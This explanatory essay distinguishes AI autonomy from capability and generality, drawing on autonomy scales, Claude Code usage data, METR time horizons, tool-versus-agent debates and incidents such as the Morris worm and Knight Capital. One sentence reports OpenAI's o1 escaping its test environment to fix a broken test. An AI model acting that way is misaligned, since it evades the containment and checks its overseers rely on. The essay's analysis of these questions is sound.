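Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the SAE levels to AI agents in general, and their version mixes the same two things. Their lowest level is for systems that can act only as the person in charge dictates, and their highest is for systems that do everything without oversight. The levels in between are for systems that automate "a single" task, then "a range" of tasks, then the majority of them. Those phrases are partly about generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel measure on a separate scale. A thermostat would rank near the bottom because it does one job, even though it runs without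 oversight.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a framework for drones and industrial robots. As VentureBeat describes it, the framework has separate axes for how much supervision a machine needs, how difficult its mission is and how unpredictable its surroundings are. A drone over an empty desert and a drone in a forest could need equally little supervision, but under the framework the forest drone would still have the harder job.

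*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and names each level after the user's role at that level.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help with parts of it. |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. |
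| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction while the agent plans and does the work. |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in mainly when an action could have serious consequences. |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, and can do little more than shut the agent down in an emergency. |

These levels don't depend on the agent's ability. In one example, the same agent handles the same research request at different levels. At level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request. At level 2, the agent does the reading and the user does the data analysis. At level 3, the agent writes the plan, and the user can tell it to drop a step but can't edit the plan directly.

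On this scale, the "user" can also be another AI. If an agent has to ask a lead agent for approval at every step, it has little autonomy by this definition, even if no human sees the requests. Anyone using the scale to judge human control therefore has to check that a human is at the top of the chain of approval.

The scales can also rate the same product differently. Suppose a programmer uses one coding assistant in two ways. During the day, the programmer and the assistant split a job. The assistant edits its share of the files without asking and reports what it changed, and the programmer can take over when necessary. At night, the assistant plans and completes an entire job alone, but it must get permission before releasing the result to customers.

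| | Sheridan and Verplank (1–10) | Feng and colleagues (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files during the day | 7: it acts, then reports | 2: the programmer is a collaborator |
| Releasing software after a night's work | 5: it acts only with approval | 4: the programmer is an approver |

The two scales rank the daytime and night-time arrangements in opposite orders. Neither is wrong, because Sheridan and Verplank's levels apply to a particular decision, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels apply to the person's part in the whole job. The level numbers don't match either. At level 5, the computer needs approval on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while the user can only watch on Feng and colleagues' scale.

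### Ability is only one of the things that matter

The coding assistant has the same abilities by day and by night, but its autonomy differs because people set it up differently. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision. Developers can make a very able agent consult its user before every action, or let a much less able one run unattended on a simple job.

They separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day doing sums that nobody checks. An agent that has dozens of tools but keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

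Access also determines what an agent can do with its independence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that recommends trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. They measure this difference separately from autonomy, as "efficacy", which depends on where the agent operates. An agent with limited influence scores 1 in a simulation, 2 if its outputs affect the world only through people, and 3 if it acts directly on physical things, even if the underlying model is identical in all three cases.

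Sometimes a system lacks access to something it needs. Wheeler recounts the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. About a second before the crash, its software determined that the car had to brake hard, but engineers had left automatic emergency braking off because they feared false alarms.

More capable systems aren't necessarily given more independent work. Henkel and colleagues reviewed 88 publications on industrial agents built on large general-purpose models, mostly language models, and compared them with an earlier review of conventional agents. Evidence of interacting with people was 37 percentage points more common among the newer agents, and evidence of dealing with uncertainty 35 points more common. Yet developers most often used them to assist users or to monitor or optimise processes, and less often to plan and schedule production, which was typical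 work for conventional agents. This may reflect the technology's immaturity as much as developers' caution, since only 9.1% of the publications had evidence oriented towards deployment.

### An oil company scores ability and permission separately

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues propose giving every agent two scores. Their framework comes out of ExxonMobil's internal process for approving AI projects. They compare an agent to an employee who could easily do a task alone but still has to ask the boss first.

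| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the agent may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results when called. | Carry out a small task each time a person calls it. |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people make decisions. | Give advice, which people then act on themselves. |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to complete a task that a person defines. | Carry out a series of steps under supervision. |
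| 4 | Work out how to reach a broad goal, and do it. | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving each step. |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt. | Run an operation under policies that people set beforehand. |

Reviewers first score what the agent can do, which sets a limit on what it may do. They then consider how much harm it could cause, whether people could reverse its actions and who would be accountable, and choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the company should redesign the system before using it.

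One of the two deployments they describe finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When a person asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent passes the work to specialised agents that locate a gap, search the logs for the cause and start a repair job. Each specialised agent is only at C3, but together they carry out an open-ended job, so Zheng and colleagues score the whole system C4. The company allows it A3, and a person monitors the work and approves consequential actions because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data downstream.

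The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can search databases, read engineering drawings and calculate what size of equipment a well needs. It scores C3, but the company allows it only A2, so it gives advice and people do the rest. Its conclusions are hard to check, and if an engineer installs the wrong equipment deep in a well, nobody can undo the decision.

The same reasoning gives different answers for different kinds of coding and control work. Zheng and colleagues say that people can undo a coding agent's changes to a project that keeps its old versions, but not the commands an agent sends to a chemical process. They place some coding tools at C3 and the most advanced at C4.

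Scoring capability and autonomy separately is clearly better than using a single scale, but the limit that capability sets on autonomy is questionable. In their table, a C1 system can't go above A1, where it acts only when a person calls it. A thermostat has no more than C1 abilities, yet it acts without being called. They also write that a less capable system may have more freedom if its scope is tight, which seems right but doesn't fit the table. The C scores also measure whether an agent can plan and act alone, not how well it does the job. An agent that plans its own market research and writes a terrible report might still get C4. The case for the framework rests on their examples, since they leave testing it across more applications to future work.

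### How much autonomy people give to coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides rare data on permitted autonomy, the independence that developers and users actually allow an agent. Most of its detailed findings concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The company measured how long each "turn" lasted, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

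The median turn length was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. The rise was smooth, but if ability alone had limited the length of turns, you would expect a jump whenever Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more independence than people were giving them. Growing trust, more ambitious projects or improvements in the product could explain the trend.

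By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for every action, though users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
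|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: beginners check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, not approving everything. That is plausible, but Anthropic sells agents and has a commercial interest in this view. The interruption figures show that experienced users were paying some attention, but not whether they caught the mistakes that mattered.

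The agent also limits its own independence. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases). People most often interrupted to correct it or supply missing technical details (32% of cases).

Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. You might want more supervision for complex work, but approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether a person reviewed the results later.

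Claude also rated how independently the agents seemed to be acting, from 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders automatically scored 7.6, while fetching medical records at someone's request scored 3.2. Sending reminders resembles the thermostat because the job is easy and nobody monitors it.

### METR's time horizon

The most famous measurement in discussions of AI autonomy is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it would be expected to complete half the time. "Length" here means how long the task takes a skilled person, so the time horizon measures difficulty in human hours. Popular accounts often describe it as the number of hours that an AI can work alone, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects that reading.

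METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, with tools but without human help, and METR fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2, whatever β is. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 8 hours would have an 80% chance of success on a task that takes a person 2 hours, 50% on one that takes 8 hours, and 20% on one that takes 32 hours. Its "80% horizon" is therefore only 2 hours, and that figure matters more to someone who needs reliable work.

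The 50% chance is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown quickly. METR estimated them at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). The last estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had.

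METR then added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in November and found rapid progress that is getting harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially.

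The same update included work that calls for judgment, where models did worse. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a long horizon on coding tasks may therefore have a much shorter one on other kinds of work.

Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that such charts badly overstate the length of real work that AI can finish. He cites data from inside OpenAI, where the length of tasks that agents completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would suggest. Some gap is to be expected, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a clear test of success, whereas a real job often depends on earlier conversations and other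 people. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, rather than someone who already knows the project.

Even a perfect measurement of real work would not show how independent an agent is. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, at a time when only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Agents typically finish tasks several times faster than people do, so a task that takes a person five hours might fit into a 42-minute turn, and the gap between the figures doesn't show how much of the agent's ability went unused. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but still thinks that together they suggest people allow agents less independence than they could handle.

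METR's tests require an agent to work unaided, so a long time horizon is useful evidence about how much people could delegate to it. But people can change how much they actually delegate at any moment. If a programmer stops requiring approval for a coding agent's actions, the agent becomes more autonomous while its time horizon stays the same.

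## Can a system have one of these properties without the others?

A system's autonomy can change while its abilities stay the same, and its generality and capability can also vary separately. If each of the three properties is rated high or low, there are eight combinations, and people have built something that roughly fits each one.

In the table below, a system has high autonomy if it works for long stretches without anyone directing it or approving its steps. It has high generality if it does many kinds of tasks. It has high capability if it does skilled work at least as well as a skilled person would.

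| Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | NSS, the chess program of the late 1950s, which played weakly |
| Low | Low | High | AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins |
| Low | High | Low | ChatGPT-3.5, which could discuss almost anything but made mistakes that a professional wouldn't |
| Low | High | High | A leading language model of 2026 that answers questions without tools |
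| High | Low | Low | A robotic lawn mower |
| High | Low | High | A high-frequency trading program; a future self-driving car that outdrives every human would be another |
| High | High | Low | Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a loop |
| High | High | High | A leading language model of 2026 with tools, left to work unattended, at least on software |

The lawn mower rates low on capability because mowing takes little skill. If capability meant only how well a system does its own job, a good mower would rate as highly as AlphaFold, so a comparison like this has to account for the job's difficulty.

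A system can be autonomous and general without being very capable, though people tend to forget about such systems, probably because they aren't very useful. One example is Auto-GPT, which was popular for a few weeks in the spring of 2023. Users gave it a goal, such as starting a business, and it wrote its own list of tasks and worked through them. It could run without asking for approval, but it often got stuck repeating itself.

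The same language model can appear in both the fourth row and the last, because the rows describe systems as people have set them up. A model on its own doesn't belong to any row.

### Four systems in more detail

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings) and goal complexity. Turning off a light is a simple goal, while choosing the interest rate for a national economy is a complex one.

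| | Autonomy | Generality | Efficacy | Goal complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy level, although AlphaGo could only play Go. Waymo's car is more autonomous than Claude but less general.

Some of the ratings are debatable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo as more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 because people had to start the chatbot's tasks and check its answers, whereas AlphaGo chose its moves without oversight. But both systems waited for a person and then produced a move or an answer unaided. Part of the reason nobody needed to check AlphaGo's moves is that they were so good, so some of the difference in autonomy may really be a difference in capability.

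None of the four scales measures capability directly. A Go program that lost to beginners could score the same as AlphaGo on all four, as long as it chose its own moves with the goal of winning.

### The Morris worm

A program can be highly autonomous without being AI. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone having to open or run anything. Morris said he wanted to demonstrate how poor network security was, and he gave the worm no instructions to damage or steal data.

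The worm had several ways of getting into a computer. It exploited a debugging feature that many administrators had left switched on in Sendmail, a program that delivered email. It also sent Finger, a program for looking up users, more text than Finger had room for. The surplus overwrote part of the computer's memory and made the computer run the worm's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords, trying variations on each user's name, then a list of 432 words it carried, then the computer's dictionary. With a password, it could log in to other machines where the same person had an account. It looked for more computers to attack from each one it entered, and it disguised itself by using the name of an ordinary system program.

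Morris had foreseen that copies might pile up, so each new copy checked whether the computer already had the worm. An administrator could have blocked the worm by making a computer always report that it was infected, so Morris programmed the worm to install itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often copies would reach each computer. If they reached an infected machine 70 times in an evening, about ten would stay. Computers became extremely slow, and restarting them didn't help for long because other computers on the network infected them again.

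Morris hadn't built a way to send the worm commands, so he couldn't tell it to stop. That night a friend at Harvard posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late to help. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and published fixes over the next few days. The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers came from a guess that about 60,000 were on the internet and that the worm had reached a tenth of them. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction put the cost of dealing with the worm at between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

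The worm found its own targets, tried another method when one failed, and kept going after its author wanted it to stop. Most people allow AI agents less independence than that today. But the worm had a fixed set of methods and couldn't learn new ones, and hardly anyone would call it AI.

### AGI as three properties at once

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, defines AGI as AI that combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence, whose initials spell AGI. He uses "intelligence" to mean competence at cognitive tasks. He thinks "human-level AI" is a poor definition because it doesn't specify which humans or which abilities, and because AI is already superhuman at some things.

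You can picture autonomy, intelligence and generality as three overlapping circles, with AGI where all three overlap. An international group of AI safety researchers who met in Singapore in May 2026 adopted this picture and placed some systems in it. AlphaFold is only in the intelligence circle, and a robotic lawn mower is only in the autonomy circle. A future self-driving car that outperforms any human driver would be in both of those circles, but outside the generality circle. The group gave no example of a system with generality and intelligence but no autonomy, though a good chatbot without tools would be one.

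Like OpenAI's charter, Aguirre's definition requires autonomy. Someone still has to set the threshold for "high" for each property.

The picture also suggests an argument about superintelligence, which usually means AI that far outperforms people in nearly every intellectual field. A self-driving car that keeps getting better at driving can only become a perfect driver. To become superintelligent, it would have to gain abilities outside driving, for instance by reprogramming itself, and a car that can do AI research is no longer narrow. So an agent that isn't general can't become superintelligent by itself.

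Part of this is true by definition, because a superintelligence has to be general. The rest depends on the agent being unable to acquire general abilities, which is plausible for a self-driving car but less so for an agent built only to design better learning algorithms. Such an agent might build a general system without being general itself, much as AlphaZero's training method produced champions at three games without containing any explanation of how to play them well. You could reply that AI research isn't narrow, since it takes programming, mathematics and judgment about experiments. That seems mostly right, but it makes the argument less reassuring, because the argument then doesn't cover the agents most likely to be counterexamples.

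The argument also doesn't cover a general-purpose model given a narrow task. A customer-service agent built on a large language model may handle only refunds, but it still has the model's other abilities.

### Karnofsky's proposal to build tools

If autonomy is separate from capability and generality, people could build systems that are highly capable and general but not autonomous. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something similar in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). He was reviewing the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he criticised it for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent.

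Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. In his terms, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, while the agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate calculating from acting in almost all software. Even Watson, which gave its own answers on Jeopardy!, could have displayed its best candidate answers with a score for each. He expected a general system in tool form to be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe", and thought people should picture AGI as a tool by default.

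*Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of tool AI with a system that has to find ways to prevent human suffering. It comes up with two plans, killing everybody and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but a person who saw both would pick the second.

However, the person sees only a summary. Drivers don't need to worry much about what Google Maps leaves out, because they care about only a few things and can look at the road. But a plan to reform a health service has thousands of consequences, and the summary might omit an important one. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute, renamed the proposal a "planning Oracle", which fairly describes a machine that answers the question "What should I do?"

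*Tools want to become agents* points out that a tool AI looking for the best plan has to consider all of its owner's resources, and that one of the most useful is the AI itself. The best plan may therefore be to let the AI act as an agent. The owner could still refuse, but would have to reject the plan that the AI rated highest.

### Turning a chatbot into an agent

Language models have since confirmed that Karnofsky's two steps can be separated, and also shown how easy it is to put them together. A chatbot's underlying model takes in text and produces more text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer writes a fairly short program around it that works like this:

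1. The program sends the model the user's goal, a list of tools, and instructions for requesting one.
2. The model produces some text. If the text contains a request for a tool, the program runs that tool.
3. The program adds the result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

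Suppose someone asks the agent to find out why a website is down. The model requests the server's error log, and the program fetches it. The model reads that the disk is full and requests a list of the largest files. Then it asks the program to delete some old backups. At each step the model continues a text, as it would in a chatbot. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same throughout.

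The programmer can also make the program ask the user before it runs each tool. The model is then close to Karnofsky's tool, since it proposes deleting the backups and a person decides. Without that check, the program deletes the backups without anyone's approval.

Running a model in a loop doesn't make it good at long tasks, as Auto-GPT's users found out. Developers now train models specifically to use tools and complete long jobs, so current chatbots have often been trained as agents. Such a model keeps its skill at using tools even when it has no access to them.

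### Gwern's case for agents

Karnofsky's proposal might work technically and still fail because people prefer agents. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will be more intelligent than tools and will outcompete them economically.

The economic argument is that requiring a person to approve everything slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the AI improves. Suppose an AI takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it. Removing the check cuts the total from 60 minutes to 50, which may not be worth it. If the AI becomes ten times as fast, the job takes 5 minutes and the check still takes 10, so removing the check cuts the total from 15 minutes to 5.

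Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess engines. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later the engine did most of the playing, and people helped by choosing among its suggestions. By about 2007 players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. People now mostly prepare the openings.

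Gwern also points out that advice is often a poor substitute for what people want. For example, they would rather be driven somewhere than be given good directions.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more if it can choose what to learn from. For example, suppose a learner has to find a hidden boundary on a scale from 0 to 1, where everything below the boundary is "safe" and everything above it is "unsafe". If it gets labelled examples at random, it needs roughly 100 of them to locate the boundary to within 0.01. If it can choose the examples, it tests 0.5 first, then the middle of whichever half contains the boundary, and so on. Each test halves the remaining range, so seven tests narrow it to 1/128, which is less than 0.01.

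AlphaGo's developers first trained it to predict moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and trying out positions that no human game contained. Gwern adds that an agent can always choose not to act, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

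The economic argument has held up well. Companies started connecting language models to tools as soon as the models were good enough, and customers wanted the result. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that, apart from customer demand, training an AI to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test that it was supposed to solve.

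The argument about learning is correct, but it only supports giving a system freedom during training, for instance inside a simulation, and doesn't necessarily support giving it freedom afterwards. Gwern counts many things as actions, including a network's choice of which parts of an image to examine and which training examples to study next. A system can do all of these while a person approves everything it does in the outside world. AlphaGo, for example, learned by acting, but could move only on its turn when it played Lee Sedol.

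Language models also acquired much of their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text, which is a very passive way to learn. Gwern replies that people wrote the text, so a model that learns to predict it also learns to imitate people pursuing goals. This is a good argument that such models contain at least a trace of agency, but they still didn't have to act to become general.

### Drexler's alternative

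In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, accepts that agents are useful but disputes that general ability has to come from one big agent. Most researchers studying superintelligence had imagined a single mind pursuing its goals. Drexler looked instead at how people produce AI, through research and development that delivers services. One service translates, another designs circuits, and others help develop new services.

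A collection of such services could do anything a general agent could. If somebody needed a task done that no existing service covered, the development services would build a new service for it. No single service would have to be general, and each could stop when its task was done. Customers could still buy agents as one product among many, but progress wouldn't depend on them.

Drexler's proposal complicates the table of eight combinations because it makes generality depend on where you draw the boundary of the system. A translation service is narrow, but the whole collection of services is general. Autonomy also depends on the boundary. If one service passes work to the next automatically, the collection may run for weeks without human involvement, even though each service only responds to requests.

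His picture seems half right so far. Companies do split large jobs among many agents with limited roles, but those agents are often copies of the same general-purpose model with different instructions. Developers found it cheaper to train one broad model than many narrow ones, so the services are much more general than their jobs require. People also want an agent they can tell to go and make money with little further supervision, which bounded services don't readily supply.

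### Do models that are good at one thing tend to be good at everything?

Whatever is possible in principle, the properties may go together in the systems people build. Benchmark scores provide some evidence about this for language models. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in language models' scores.

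The basic method is to look for the weighted sum of all the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If *K* benchmarks all have the same positive correlation *r* with one another, this sum accounts for the following share of the variation:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With 12 unrelated benchmarks, *r* is 0 and the share is only 1/12, or about 8%. If *r* is 0.79, the share is (1 + 11 × 0.79) / 12, or about 81%. Those are realistic numbers. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, took scores from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 benchmarks. One sum accounted for 79% of the variation among the 96 model configurations that had taken all 12. (A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.)

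Other analyses also found that one dimension dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor behind 75% of the variation among 156 models, although its data came from the same leaderboard operator as Zhu's. The research group Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this pattern to put models and benchmarks on a single scale.

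Much of the agreement between benchmarks arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Zhu adjusted the scores for release date, the leading factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the margin of error on that drop included zero. The number of factors also depends on the researcher's rules. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors, for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

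The leading factor may also explain less of the variation in newer models' scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, divided models by period and compared their scores on four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The leading component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% from September 2024, when models trained for step-by-step reasoning arrived. The last group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence at best. Scores on several of the tests were also close to the maximum by then, which left little variation to analyse.

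On autonomy, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found signs that skill at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, varies partly separately from general capability. The first component, general capability, accounted for about half the variation in its data. A second component, on the borderline of statistical significance, gave positive weights to several agentic benchmarks and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The author named it "Claudiness" and suggested that Anthropic had focused on agentic coding, which brought little improvement in mathematics.

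Zhu also looked for a separate factor for agentic skill, using stricter rules. Four of the 12 benchmarks represent paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. They didn't form their own factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four benchmarks were linked to the same one, but the factors were strongly correlated. Three factors also predicted models' scores on these four benchmarks slightly better than a single average did, explaining 81% of the variation instead of 77%. But they improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks too, and the advantage disappeared with a different type of statistical model. Agentic skill therefore seems to vary mostly with other abilities and only a little independently.

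Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for why scores rise together. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on very different tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, as is developers' spending on training data for particular industries.

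A general factor, which is easy to confuse with generality, describes how scores vary across a group of systems, not how much any one of them can do. If three models scored 5%, 10% and 15% on every test, their scores would have a perfect general factor, although none of them would do well on any test. Nearly all the systems in these analyses are general-purpose language models. The correlations would have been lower if the researchers had included narrow systems such as Stockfish and AlphaFold.

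### Distinct but correlated

Two properties are distinct if one can change while the other stays the same. Distinct properties can still be correlated, so that knowing one helps you predict the other. A car's price and its top speed are distinct, because a dealer can cut the price without changing the engine, but they are strongly correlated among the cars on sale.

A single example is enough to show that two properties are distinct. The Morris worm is one for autonomy and capability, and so is a coding agent whose user switches off the approvals. Whether two properties are correlated depends on which systems you count. Across the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated, the correlation between autonomy and generality is about −0.4, but they chose the four to be different from one another. Among the products of the leading AI companies, it would probably be positive, because those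 companies are making their models broader and more skilled while also selling them as agents.

Gwern's economic argument is therefore a prediction that generality and autonomy will be correlated. Even if it is entirely right, and nearly every capable general system ends up running as an agent, each of those agents would still have a version that only gives advice. The correlation could also weaken if customers had a few bad experiences or insurers started charging more for unsupervised work.

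The benchmark studies don't cover how much autonomy a system is allowed, because agentic benchmarks, such as METR's time horizons, measure ability. A model's lead on a general leaderboard suggests that it would also make a good agent, but finding out whether anyone checks its work would require asking its users.

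## What does each property contribute to the risk of harm?

Capability, generality and autonomy lead to harm in different ways, so a safeguard that works for one may do nothing about another. For example, having a person approve every action helps when a system makes mistakes, but not when that person wants to hurt somebody.

### Capability can do harm through people

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, described an experiment with a drug-discovery model that proposed new molecules and normally avoided any that looked poisonous. For a conference on the misuse of science, they reversed its objective so that it favoured poisonous molecules. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers didn't make any of them.

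The model was narrow and had hardly any autonomy, since it only added molecules to a list. The danger came from its skill at predicting which molecules are poisonous. A model needs this skill to avoid poisons, but the skill is equally useful for finding them. Any improvement in the model's ability to avoid toxic drugs would also improve the reversed version.

To turn a list of molecules into a weapon, somebody would still need the ingredients, many of which governments control, and the skill to make the substance without dying. These obstacles matter a great deal, but they are all outside the model.

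A year earlier, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) had written in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* that the harm AI does is limited to "power that we put directly in their control". The drug-discovery model controlled nothing, so the harm it could do depended on what people might do with its output. Williams and Yampolskiy had some reason to worry more about accidents than misuse, because they found some degree of malicious intent in only eight of the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures. That evidence is now out of date. In the research priorities from the Singapore meeting on AI safety, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report a steep rise in misuse, particularly in cyber attacks and sexual images.

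To prevent misuse, developers have to restrict who can use a model or use filters to block dangerous answers. Filters protect people only where they are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months.

### Autonomy lets a mistake repeat

On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost the company more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It followed fixed rules, and few people would call it AI.

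According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against Knight, a technician missed one of the company's eight servers when installing new code. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but never deleted it, so on the missed server the switch still turned it on. The function was meant to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares, but Knight had moved the part of the program that kept count in 2005, so the server kept sending orders. Knight's system made about four million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

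Knight's staff couldn't tell what was going wrong. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, and the old function started up on those as well. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed those messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

A rough formula explains how autonomy made this so expensive:

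total harm = harm per action × actions per minute × minutes until someone stops it

Knight lost about $115 per mistake, at 89,000 mistakes a minute for 45 minutes, or $460 million in total. A large trading company can easily afford to lose $115. A clerk making the same mistake by hand once a minute would have lost about $5,000 in the same 45 minutes.

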